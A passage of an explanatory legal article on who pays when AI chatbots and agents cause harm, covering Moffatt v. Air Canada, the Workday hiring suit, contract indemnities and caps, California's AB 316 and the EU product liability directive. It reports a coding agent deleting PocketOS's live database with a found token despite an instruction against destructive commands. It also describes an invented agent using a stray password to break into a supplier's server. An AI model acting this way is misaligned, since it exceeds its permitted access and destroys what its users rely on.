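Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot wrote that a passenger who had already traveled could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt paid the ordinary fare and applied for the discount on November 17. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

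In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation and ruled for Moffatt. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its chatbot's statement was wrong, that the airline had been careless about its accuracy, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money.

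Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for the whole site. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

The airline had to pay C$812.02. That was C$650.88 for the difference in fares, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

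The decision carries little weight as precedent. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analyzed the problem rather superficially. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the tribunal decided the case on paper. Air Canada did not explain what kind of chatbot it was using. A US judge could adopt the reasoning but would not have to.

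The case also leaves open whether a clear contract term could have protected Air Canada. The airline said its tariff, the terms on which it carries passengers, excluded the claim, but the tribunal rejected this defense for lack of proof because the airline never provided a copy.

Air Canada lost because it had been careless, not simply because its chatbot was wrong. If the shoe shop tested its agent every month on a hundred questions about returns, it could argue that it had taken reasonable care, whereas Air Canada had no such evidence.

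### Workday and the rejected applicants

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers that screened applicants with its software. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs at those companies since 2017 and was turned down for every one. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and had a rejection by 1:50 a.m.

US laws against job discrimination apply to employers, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, meaning a person or company that acts for it. Workday said it was only a software vendor, but in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that it could be an agent. According to Mobley, employers had handed Workday a job they traditionally do themselves, deciding whom to reject and whom to interview.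 Lin saw nothing in the statutes to suggest that handing this job to software was different from handing it to a person.

She contrasted Workday with a company that makes spreadsheets. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and delete everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in choosing. A recruiting agent that reads résumés, ranks them and sends rejections by itself does far more of the choosing. Under this theory, the more a product decides for itself, the more exposed its vendor is to liability.

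Lin also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were exempt as well, it seemed to Lin that nobody would be liable.

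The judge dismissed two other parts of the case, ruling that Workday was not an employment agency because it did not find candidates for employers, and that Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting the company meant to discriminate. His main remaining claims were for disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent.

A judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Lin has not found that the software discriminates or that employers let it make decisions.

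In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants with age claims so that they could join the case, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 she let claims under California's employment discrimination law continue. Workday had argued that it could be liable under that law only if its customers were. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin disagreed and treated Workday as directly liable for its own part in the screening.

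In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class that could include millions of applicants. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that a court can decide once whether Workday's screening design discriminates, because Workday used the same design for all its customers. Workday filed its opposition on November 10 and also asked Lin to break up the group of 15,000. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that she had not yet ruled on that request and will hear arguments on the class in March.

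Workday argues that each employer sets up the software differently and makes its own hiring decisions. Its spokesperson told ITPro, for *'The claims in the suit are false'*, that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". If the court accepts this argument, rejected applicants will have more reason to sue the employers. The employers could not avoid liability by blaming Workday, because Lin's order repeats an older rule that an employer cannot escape liability by delegating its hiring.

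*Moffatt* makes the business that deploys the software responsible to the public, and *Mobley* may let an outsider hold the vendor liable too. Neither outcome depended on a contract between the business and its vendor. Mobley had not signed Workday's agreements with its customers, so they could not stop him from suing. Those agreements could still matter if Workday lost and asked employers to reimburse it.

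*Mobley* depends on how the discrimination statutes define an employer, so it would not help a customer whose shoes the shop refused to take back. She would have to sue Meta under another law, such as negligence or product liability.

### Which terms US courts enforce

In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the US Supreme Court wrote, "It goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty." A Waffle House employee had agreed to arbitrate any dispute. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, was not a party to that agreement, so it could sue the company in court and seek money for him. A Mondaq article applies the same rule to AI vendors' contracts and adds that courts may scrutinize a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent in practice.

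However, someone who isn't a party to one contract may be a party to another. The shoe customer never saw the shop's agreement with Meta, but she probably accepted Meta's consumer terms when she joined WhatsApp or Instagram. If she sued Meta, the company would rely on any liability limit in those terms.

**Indemnities for deliberate wrongs.** Courts often refuse to make one party pay for another's crime or intentional harm. In *Austro v. Niagara Mohawk* (1985), New York's highest court held that public policy voids an indemnity only to the extent that it covers intentionally caused injury. California's Civil Code voids an indemnity for a future act if the person who commits the act knows at the time that it is unlawful.

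If a provider's managers learned that an agent was inside a stranger's server and left it there to get the data, the provider could not make a customer pay for the resulting losses in either state. But a provider whose only fault was testing its model badly probably could under the New York rule, and most losses from AI agents look more like the result of carelessness than malice.

The same distinction affects the Hawley–Murphy bill. A developer that left out reasonable safeguards would usually have been careless, so New York's rule would probably let it collect on an indemnity for the civil damages. In California, a customer could also cite section 1668 of the Civil Code, which rejects contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for its own "violation of law, whether willful or negligent". The provider would reply that an indemnity does not exempt it from anything, since the victim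 can still sue it and collect. That is a reasonable reading of the words, but a provider that can pass the damages on to someone else has in practice escaped most of the responsibility.

**Indemnities for the provider's own negligence.** Businesses can generally agree to indemnify each other for negligence, but some courts require clear wording. Under *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987), a Texas court will not make one company pay for another's negligence unless the contract says so specifically. California courts are more flexible but have also read general indemnities narrowly. The shop's promise to Meta covers claims arising from the shop's use of a Business Agent. If Meta were held liable for training the model carelessly, the shop could argue that it never clearly agreed to pay for Meta's negligence. This is probably the shop's best argument against the indemnity, but it would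 depend on the exact wording and on which state's law applied.

**Indemnities under discrimination law.** Some federal statutes also restrict reimbursement. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), the owner of apartment buildings that were hard for disabled people to use sought full reimbursement from its architect. The federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and nearby states rejected the claim because an owner that could pass on all its liability would have less reason to obey the law. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, was less strict in *City of Los Angeles v. AECOM Services* (2017) and let the city pursue a contractor for the contractor's own share of the fault.

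If Workday loses and has a broad indemnity from an employer, the employer could cite both decisions to argue that Workday must pay for its own discrimination, and that *AECOM* at most lets Workday recover the part the employer caused, for example by choosing a biased setting. No court has yet applied these cases to AI hiring software.

**Caps and exclusions.** Courts usually uphold one-sided terms between businesses, reasoning that companies can read contracts, buy insurance or go elsewhere. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model sales law that courts often apply to software, lets parties exclude consequential damages unless the exclusion is unconscionable. It presumes an exclusion is unconscionable when a consumer product injures a person, but not when the loss is commercial. In *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), New York's highest court enforced a limit on damages against an insurer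 even though the software supplier had deliberately abandoned the job to save money.

Courts still refuse to enforce some limits on a supplier's liability. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), New York's highest court held that a fire alarm company could not rely on its liability cap if it had been grossly negligent. Anthropic's contract has no exception for gross negligence, but courts would add one where New York law applies. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), a dispute between two companies, California's Supreme Court ruled that a contract cannot limit damages for willful injury, though it can limit them for an ordinary breach of contract.

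Courts occasionally refuse to enforce a standard term against a small business. In *A&M Produce v. FMC* (1982), a farming company bought a tomato-sorting machine that did not work properly. The seller's form disclaimed all warranties and excluded consequential damages. A California appeals court enforced neither term, because the buyer had no real chance to negotiate and could not have judged beforehand how the machine would perform.

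The shoe shop could make much the same case about an AI agent, because the shop cannot negotiate with Meta or inspect the model. But courts rarely accept this argument from a business, and a shop paying a few cents per message would have trouble claiming that it expected the provider to insure its sales. A business would be unwise to sign a contract assuming that a judge will later remove the worst terms.

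English law gives businesses somewhat more help, because a 1977 statute controls many exclusions and limits of liability in commercial contracts. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) warns AI suppliers that a general exclusion of "all loss arising from AI output" may protect them less than they expect, especially if it conflicts with their other promises in the contract. Meta's suspended phrase "any and all risks" was about as general.

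### California's AB 316

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*. In lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI, the section bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The state Assembly gave the bill final approval by 78 votes to 0, although the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

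The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The statute creates no new right to sue, so a plaintiff must sue under an existing claim, such as negligence. Defendants can still raise other defenses, including foreseeability.

That defense could partly revive the old argument. The careful parts distributor, whose agent got around its restrictions after a model update, could not argue in a California court that the agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that no reasonable business would have foreseen the break-in. The two arguments rest on nearly the same facts, though unforeseeability gets harder to argue with each published incident.

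AB 316 does not address contracts. If PocketOS sued Cursor in California over its deleted database, Cursor could not argue in defense that the agent acted autonomously, but it could still rely on a liability cap. An indemnity would also remain in force, since the statute allows a defendant to argue that someone else was at fault and does not stop two companies from agreeing who will pay.

### The AI LEAD Act

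The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), an earlier US Senate bill from Hawley and Dick Durbin, would restrict contracts directly. Section 201 would bar a developer from using its contract with a deployer to take away rights, close off a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm from a defective product. Courts could not enforce such a term. The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including for commercial purposes, so the shoe shop would count as one.

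The bill would most clearly apply to a clause that made customers assume "any and all risks". A cap of twelve months' fees is harder to judge because the bill does not define "unreasonably". The furniture retailer that lost $150,000 on sofas in the wrong color paid $2,000 a month, so such a cap would limit its recovery to $24,000. The provider would argue that a customer paying that fee cannot reasonably expect more.

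The bill does not mention a deployer's promise to indemnify a developer. Such a promise does not limit what the victim can recover, so a provider could argue that section 201 does not prohibit it. The deployer would have a good counterargument under section 302. If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, that section lets the victim hold the deployer liable in the developer's place, and the deployer may then seek reimbursement from the developer, including legal fees. An indemnity would take away that right, though the right may be worth little because the developer would often have no money.

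Section 302 would also let many deployers out of lawsuits early. A judge would have to dismiss the deployer if the developer was in the case and able to pay, unless the deployer had substantially modified the product or had intentionally misused it and so caused the harm. If the shop's customers sued under the act over the wrong answer about returns, and Meta was also a defendant, the shop could be dismissed from that claim, but it would still face any separate claim under state consumer law.

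The bill is less clear about a business's own losses. It counts financial injury as harm, and its headings refer to "harm to business or consumer". But its list of who may sue names the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, not companies, so PocketOS might have no claim under the act. It could still sue under state law and ask the court to ignore an unreasonable cap, because section 201 protects state-law claims too.

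The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on September 29, 2025, the day it was introduced. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, a page on a legislation-tracking site, still listed the bill as only introduced. Like the Hawley–Murphy bill, the bill will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further than the United States, but its rules mostly protect people rather than companies. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of negligence. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service on or after December 9, 2026.

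Under the directive, only a human being, not a company, counts as an injured person. That person can claim for death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes.

Suppose a landlord's AI agent ignores a minimum temperature and turns off the heating in January. The pipes burst and ruin €4,000 of a tenant's furniture. Under the directive, the tenant could claim from the agent's manufacturer. If the tenant were a design company and the furniture were for its office, it would have no claim. PocketOS could not claim for its business database either, and the furniture retailer could not claim for its unwanted sofas.

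A consumer who loses only money is in the same position. The directive covers financial losses that result from an injury, damaged property or lost data, but a wrong answer about a refund causes none of these. The shoe customer would have to rely on ordinary contract or consumer law, which the directive leaves in place.

Article 15 of the directive forbids any contract term that limits or excludes liability toward an injured person the directive protects, so the heating agent's manufacturer could not use a cap or a disclaimer against the tenant. The manufacturer also could not reduce what it owed by proving that the landlord had been careless too. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they must presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These evidence rules could matter a great deal with AI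 models, because the provider holds nearly all the evidence about how it trained and tested them.

Article 15 applies only "in relation to the injured person". Once the manufacturer has paid the tenant, it can still seek money from other companies liable for the same damage, and national law decides how much effect a contract between them has. The directive recognizes one such contract term, in which a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product agrees in advance not to seek money from that company for a defect in the software.

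A business customer could also count as a manufacturer without writing any code, because the definition includes a company that presents itself as the maker by putting its own name or trademark on a product. A heating company that rented an agent from an AI provider and sold it to households under its own brand would qualify. An injured household could then sue the heating company, which could recover money from the provider only through its contract or national law.

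All 27 member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that many were making no progress. An injured person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until the country has written it into law, so protection will probably start later in some states than in others.

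### New York's warning to makers of agents

No comparable US statute stops a provider from relying on its terms against a consumer who accepted them. But a New York enforcement attorney, whose November 18 warning Hill reported, thought product liability might be a way around such terms.

A product liability claim does not depend on a promise in a contract. A user could argue that a payment agent was defective because it could empty an account without asking for confirmation. But most US states do not let people use product liability to recover purely financial losses, such as $5,000 that an agent sent to the wrong person. This limit is known as the economic loss rule. The user would have to persuade a court to make an exception, or use a different law, such as a state ban on deceptive practices.

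New York officials have taken two further steps that could matter more than the remark. On November 17 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce AI safety laws and support other investigations that involve AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), companies that deploy or use AI are exposed as well as those that develop it. On December 3 the state's top banking regulator opened an inquiry into how financial companies use AI agents and what controls they have, as Hill reports in *NY Probes Risks Of Agentic AI Use In Consumer Finance* (2026). The regulator may propose new consumer safeguards, which a bank that rents its agent could have to meet itself, even if its contract made the provider responsible for the agent's mistakes.

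## Two losses followed from the agent to the party that pays

The deletion of PocketOS's database is an unusually well-documented example of a business's own loss, because both the company's founder and its cloud host published accounts of it. The example of an outsider's claim uses an invented retailer, because the Hugging Face break-in involved no business customer.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, PocketOS's coding agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of its software for testing. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent deleted a storage volume at Railway, the cloud host, to fix a mismatch in login details. It used an access token it had found. PocketOS had created this one to add and remove web domains,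 but the token gave full control of the account. A single command took nine seconds to delete the company's live data and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy, and that it had broken an instruction against destructive commands. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence of why it acted, but nobody disputes what the agent did, since Railway published the same command.

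Rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived on Saturday morning to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The newest backup he could find was three months old. Customers who had signed up since then were missing from the restored database, although the payment processor was still billing them.

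Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had connected with Crane. The 30 minutes don't include the earlier wait. Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

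In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the data came from "disaster backups" that Railway keeps at another site in case of fire or hardware failure. PocketOS could not have counted on them. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on April 13, and a Railway employee replied that deletion through this command was immediate and permanent.

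PocketOS and the rental companies lost mostly staff time in the incident, and Railway paid for the recovery. Neither Crane's post nor Railway's gives a figure for the loss or mentions compensation. Crane had contacted lawyers before the data was restored. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its story includes no reply from either.

### What PocketOS could have claimed

If the data had been lost permanently, PocketOS would have found little help in its suppliers' contracts. Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to January 13, 2026, a customer that turns on a feature that runs code without human review assumes "all risks" of doing so, including data loss, and is "solely responsible" for the results.

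Anysphere's clause is very similar to the wording Meta suspended, but it covers only a feature that the customer has chosen to turn on. It also predates the Hawley–Murphy bill by more than eight months. It is a better example than Meta's draft of the contracts Dickinson Wright warned about, because it was apparently in force and plainly covers what an agent does.

Nobody at PocketOS approved the deletion, so the company had probably turned on automatic execution, although Crane doesn't mention it. He could still argue that Cursor's safeguards failed. Cursor advertises guardrails in its documentation that can stop commands from destroying a live system. According to Crane, a Cursor employee also acknowledged a "critical bug" in December 2025, after an agent kept running commands a user had told it not to run.

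Even if that argument defeated the clause on automatic execution, the rest of the contract would still apply. Anysphere supplies the software "as is", excludes liability for lost profits, and caps its liability at the greater of six months' payments or $100. A separately negotiated agreement would replace these terms, but Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had one.

Railway's standard *Terms of Service* also cap damages and make customers responsible for securing their credentials. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) is stricter about data. It requires customers to make their own backups and excludes any payment for losing or recovering data. It caps other damages at twelve months' payments, with exceptions for fraud, willful misconduct and gross negligence. PocketOS may have been on either contract.

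Under the enterprise agreement, PocketOS would therefore have needed to prove gross negligence. The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations and that nothing warned him this one could delete data. Abdelwahab answers that Railway offers narrower tokens, for a single workspace or project, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both could be right, because a token limited to the live project might still have been able to delete that project's data.

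Railway has since changed the command so customers have 48 hours to undo a deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reads Railway's post as admitting some fault. US courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of negligence, though PocketOS could still quote the concession about the setup process. Railway could reply that its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and that PocketOS had left the token where the agent could read it. A judge might well see ordinary carelessness on both sides, in which case the cap and the exclusions would still apply.

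Suppose the data had never come back and PocketOS had spent $30,000 on staff time and refunds. If it paid Anysphere $400 a month and Railway $500 a month, the caps would be $2,400 and $6,000. PocketOS would pay at least $21,600 itself even if it won both claims in full, and probably more, since the enterprise agreement excludes the cost of recovering data.

PocketOS bought the agent from Anysphere, so Anthropic's business terms would probably not limit a claim against Anthropic. But PocketOS would have to show that the fault lay in the model rather than in the software Anysphere built around it. A product liability claim would also have to overcome the economic loss rule. Crane has said he will write separately about the model's part in the incident.

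The rental companies could also have made claims. They pay PocketOS for its software, so PocketOS is their provider, and its contracts with them would determine much of what it owed. If they had also sued Anysphere, PocketOS would not automatically have had to cover Anysphere's costs. Anysphere's terms require a customer to indemnify it mainly when the customer misuses the product, breaks the terms or the law, or supplies material that violates someone else's rights. A customer that let the agent read payment card data could easily owe this indemnity, because the terms prohibit sending Anysphere data that is subject to card-industry security rules.

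*Nine Seconds*, an article by the New York law firm Wilk Auslander, treats legal responsibility for such incidents as an open question but says courts have consistently looked to the company that deployed the AI. PocketOS both deployed the AI and suffered the loss, so under that approach it would bear the loss itself.

### A retailer whose agent breaks into a supplier's server

This example is invented, and its figures leave out insurance. A retailer pays a provider $60,000 a year for an agent that reorders stock. The agent finds the password to a supplier's server in an old spreadsheet on the retailer's system. Nobody had told it to use the password, but it logs in to check delivery dates and corrupts the supplier's order records. The supplier loses $900,000.

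**In Version A, the supplier sues only the retailer.** The supplier already does business with the retailer and can trace the login to it, so it may not sue anyone else. The supplier wins the full $900,000 and the retailer spends $200,000 on its defense, so the retailer loses $1,100,000 in total. If their contract makes the provider liable to the retailer for at most one year's fees, the retailer gets $60,000 back and is left with a loss of $1,040,000.

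*AI Deliverables and Liability* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) notes that vendors defend such caps by pointing to their fees. This provider would need more than 18 years of the retailer's fees to cover the $1,100,000. Some caps are much lower than one year's fees. Jones Walker, a law firm, cites a study in which 88% of AI vendors capped their liability, often at one month's subscription fee. Under that cap, the retailer would recover $5,000 and be left with $1,095,000.

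The retailer might not recover even the $60,000. It has to show that the provider broke a promise, which is difficult if the agent came "as is". The provider could also argue that money paid to a supplier is an indirect loss, which most of these contracts exclude. If the retailer spent $30,000 on lawyers and won, it would keep only $30,000.

**In Version B, the supplier sues both companies.** The court assigns $500,000 of the loss to the retailer and $400,000 to the provider, and each pays its own share. The retailer's defense costs another $200,000, so it pays $700,000 in total. But if it has given the provider an enforceable indemnity, it also owes the provider's $400,000 share and $150,000 in legal fees. Its total rises to $1,250,000, which is $350,000 more than the supplier's $900,000 loss.

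| | Paid to the supplier | Retailer's lawyers | Owed under the indemnity | Recovered from the provider | Retailer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no recovery from the provider | $900,000 | $200,000 | – | – | $1,100,000 |
| A, recovery up to the cap | $900,000 | $200,000 | – | $60,000 | $1,040,000 |
| B, no indemnity | $500,000 | $200,000 | – | – | $700,000 |
| B, with an indemnity | $500,000 | $200,000 | $550,000 | – | $1,250,000 |

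Without an indemnity, the retailer is $340,000 better off if the supplier also sues the provider, even compared with recovering the full cap in Version A. With an indemnity, it is $210,000 worse off than if it were the only defendant, because it pays for a second set of lawyers and recovers nothing from the provider.

A full indemnity also means that the retailer pays the same amount however the court divides fault. If the court had held the provider responsible for $800,000 and the retailer for only $100,000, the retailer would still pay $1,250,000, which covers the whole loss and both companies' legal fees.

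### If the Hawley–Murphy bill were law

**Version C** keeps the break-in but supposes that Congress has passed the bill as press reports describe it. The supplier's claim against the provider would become much easier if the provider also developed the agent. Under the developer test that MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes, the supplier could rely on missing safeguards and would not have to prove intent, which the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) requires.

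The supplier would also have an easier claim against a reckless retailer, such as one that knew the agent had tried stolen passwords before. The bill would help the supplier much less against a careful retailer, though the supplier could still sue that retailer for negligence under state law.

If the supplier proved its case against both companies and the court divided the loss as in Version B, the retailer's total would again be $700,000 without an indemnity and $1,250,000 with one. The bill would make a much bigger difference to a careful retailer that had signed an indemnity. Suppose the supplier sues both companies under current law and loses because it can't prove intent or negligence. The retailer pays $200,000 for its own defense and, under the indemnity, $150,000 for the provider's, for a total of $350,000.

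Under the bill, the supplier still loses against the careful retailer but wins $900,000 from the provider over its missing safeguards. The indemnity makes the retailer reimburse the provider, which raises the retailer's total to $1,250,000. A law meant to make AI developers pay would therefore cost a blameless customer another $900,000. If there were no indemnity, the retailer would pay $200,000 with or without the bill.

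This result depends on a court enforcing an indemnity for the provider's own violation of the bill, and it is uncertain whether a court would. The retailer's total could also stay close to $200,000 if the indemnity excludes claims that arise from the provider's own violations of law, as the one in Anthropic's contract does.

If the provider had built its agent on another company's model, the supplier might also sue the model's developer. The retailer would have promised the developer nothing, but the provider might have agreed to indemnify the developer. The provider could then try to recover any payment to the developer from the retailer, if the retailer's indemnity was broad enough.

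Murphy wants the heads of big AI companies to face prison, and no indemnity could transfer a prison term. A contract between the retailer and the provider binds only those two companies, so a court would still sentence the person it convicted, whether that was the head of the provider or a manager at the retailer who noticed the break-in and left the agent running.

It is less clear who would pay the costs of a criminal case. Suppose the provider spent $600,000 defending its chief executive and the jury acquitted. The provider might bill the retailer, calling this an expense arising from the use of the agent. The retailer would reply that it had agreed to cover lawsuits by outsiders, not prosecutions, and the wording of the indemnity would probably decide the matter. Courts are generally reluctant to make one company pay another's criminal fine, especially for a deliberate crime. The threat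 of prison would therefore still deter the provider's executives even if customers reimbursed all civil damages.

### Assumptions that change the result

**Proof of fault.** All the payments to the supplier depend on it proving its case. If it sued only the retailer and lost, the retailer would usually still pay $200,000 for its own defense, because US courts rarely make the loser pay the winner's lawyers.

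When the business and its provider blame each other, Mayer Brown expects the outcome to depend on the contract, the agent's safeguards, how much the business had modified the agent, and the instructions the business gave it. If the retailer had told the agent to get the delivery dates "however you can", the court might raise the retailer's share from $500,000 to $700,000. Without an indemnity, the retailer's total would then be $900,000.

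If the supplier had also been careless, for example by posting the password on a public web page, a court hearing a negligence claim might reduce the supplier's damages by, say, 20%, or $180,000. The retailer's final cost in Version A would then fall from $1,040,000 to $860,000.

**The CFAA's $5,000 threshold.** The statute counts only the cost of responding to a break-in and revenue lost because service was interrupted toward the minimum loss for a civil suit. Suppose the agent had copied the supplier's prices without damaging anything, and the supplier lost $896,000 in sales to competitors who saw them and spent $4,000 checking its server. Many courts would count only $4,000 of that $900,000 loss, so the supplier could not sue under the CFAA on the basis of its losses. It would have to rely on state law, such as trade secret law. The Hawley–Murphy bill might keep the threshold, since it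 would apply parts of the CFAA to agents, but MeriTalk's report doesn't mention the threshold.

**Exceptions to the cap.** OpenAI's business contract and Railway's enterprise agreement both lift the cap for gross negligence. Under such an exception, a retailer that proved the provider grossly negligent in Version A could seek the full $1,100,000 instead of $60,000. It would still have to show that its payment to the supplier was a direct loss. Anysphere's standard terms have no such exception, so its customers would have to persuade a court to add one.

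The standard terms at OpenAI and Anthropic don't cap a customer's indemnity to the provider. If the retailer had negotiated a cap of one year's fees, it would owe the provider $60,000 in Version B instead of $550,000, and its total would be $760,000.

If the provider went bankrupt before paying anything, the retailer in Version A would probably lose most or all of its $60,000. In Version B, the result would depend on the state. Some states make each defendant pay only its own share, so the supplier would not recover the provider's $400,000 share and the retailer would still pay $700,000. Other states let the supplier collect the whole loss from either defendant, which would bring the retailer's total to $1,100,000.

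The retailer might also run out of money. If it started with $800,000 and paid the supplier $500,000 and its own lawyers $200,000, it would have $100,000 left for the $550,000 it owed under the indemnity. The provider would have to cover the other $450,000.

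## Contract changes, insurance and controls open to a deploying business

The retailer whose agent broke into a supplier's server paid $550,000 more because it had promised to cover its provider's losses. Removing that promise would probably help the retailer more than any other change a provider is likely to accept. But many businesses can't change their contracts, so they have to rely on insurance and on limiting what their agents can do.

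### Contract terms to ask for

Suppliers usually provide agents "as is" unless the customer negotiates hard, according to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* argues that such terms made some sense when a person would check a tool's output, but make less sense for agents, which save money by working alone. A company that outsources a job to human contractors normally gets promises about their performance, but Faegre Drinker says these are uncommon in off-the-shelf agent contracts.

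The best place to start is the customer's promise to indemnify the provider. If the provider won't delete it, the customer can ask to limit it to harm caused by the customer's data, instructions or misuse. The customer can also ask for an exception for the provider's own violations of law, and point out that Anthropic's standard contract already has one. The provider gives up less than it might seem, because a small customer couldn't pay a large judgment.

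A higher liability cap helps less. Foley's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions* recommends "realistic" caps because standard ones stop at the fees paid. Kingsley Napley (2026), a UK law firm, finds that many stop at a fraction of those fees. With a cap of five years' fees for harm its agent caused, the retailer could have recovered $300,000 instead of $60,000, but it would still have lost $800,000. The contract should also list payments to outsiders and the cost of restoring data as direct losses, so the provider can't call them indirect.

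The most valuable promise, and the hardest to get, is an indemnity from the provider for failed safeguards. It would work best with the schedule of permitted actions that Mayer Brown recommends. If the schedule had limited the retailer's agent to five named systems and the agent had entered a sixth, the provider would have to pay without the retailer proving negligence. The provider would probably want an exception for customers that leave passwords unsecured, as the retailer had. Mayer Brown also suggests specifying in the schedule how a customer's changes to the agent affect the provider's promises.

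Observer's *A.I. Needs an Audit Trail. It Also Needs Someone to Own It* (2026) warns that even a good indemnity doesn't prevent a lawsuit and almost certainly has a cap. An indemnity from a startup with $300,000 in the bank is also worth little.

Providers rarely promise that an agent will be accurate, but they may agree to follow "good industry practice", a standard that Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* describes in UK contracts. For agents, this might include testing for invented answers before launch, starting with tightly restricted tasks and telling users about known limitations. A customer could then claim if the provider had skipped the tests, but not just because the agent got something wrong.

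A customer may need access to the provider's logs to recover anything, though access doesn't by itself reduce a loss. The retailer would know what it told the agent, but the provider would know whether its monitoring had flagged the login and whether anyone had looked at the alert. Without those records, the retailer would struggle to prove gross negligence, which under some contracts is the only ground for recovering more than the cap.

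Hunton's *“Rogue” AI Agents* advises customers to negotiate over audit rights, notice of incidents and changes to the model. With 30 days' notice, the parts distributor whose agent got around its restrictions after an update could have first tested the new model on a copy of its system. A provider will reasonably want to install urgent security fixes without waiting. If the contract doesn't mention updates, Mayer Brown expects customers to argue that an update breaches the duty of good faith if it makes the agent worse, but a clear clause would be much easier to enforce.

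The contract should also cover a sudden loss of service. On June 12, 2026, the US government told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down for every customer. Shumaker's *9 Insidious Ways that AI Agents Increase Your Risk* notes that refunds of prepaid fees rarely cover the cost of an interruption, and advises keeping a tested alternative.

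### Businesses that can't negotiate

A bank that spends $5 million a year with a provider can get many of these terms. According to Reworked, a trade publication, providers could reasonably concede far more than they do in most enterprise contracts. But a shop on WhatsApp can't get any of these terms. Meta's suspended Commercial Terms weren't negotiable, and the only opt-out they described was from arbitration, according to National Law Review.

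Businesses in between can choose among suppliers. Mayer Brown cites a count of more than 70,000 AI startups, many of which need customers badly enough to bargain. Even a company that can't change a contract can compare several and pick one without a broad indemnity. This only takes the time needed to read them, though the provider with the best terms may not have the best agent.

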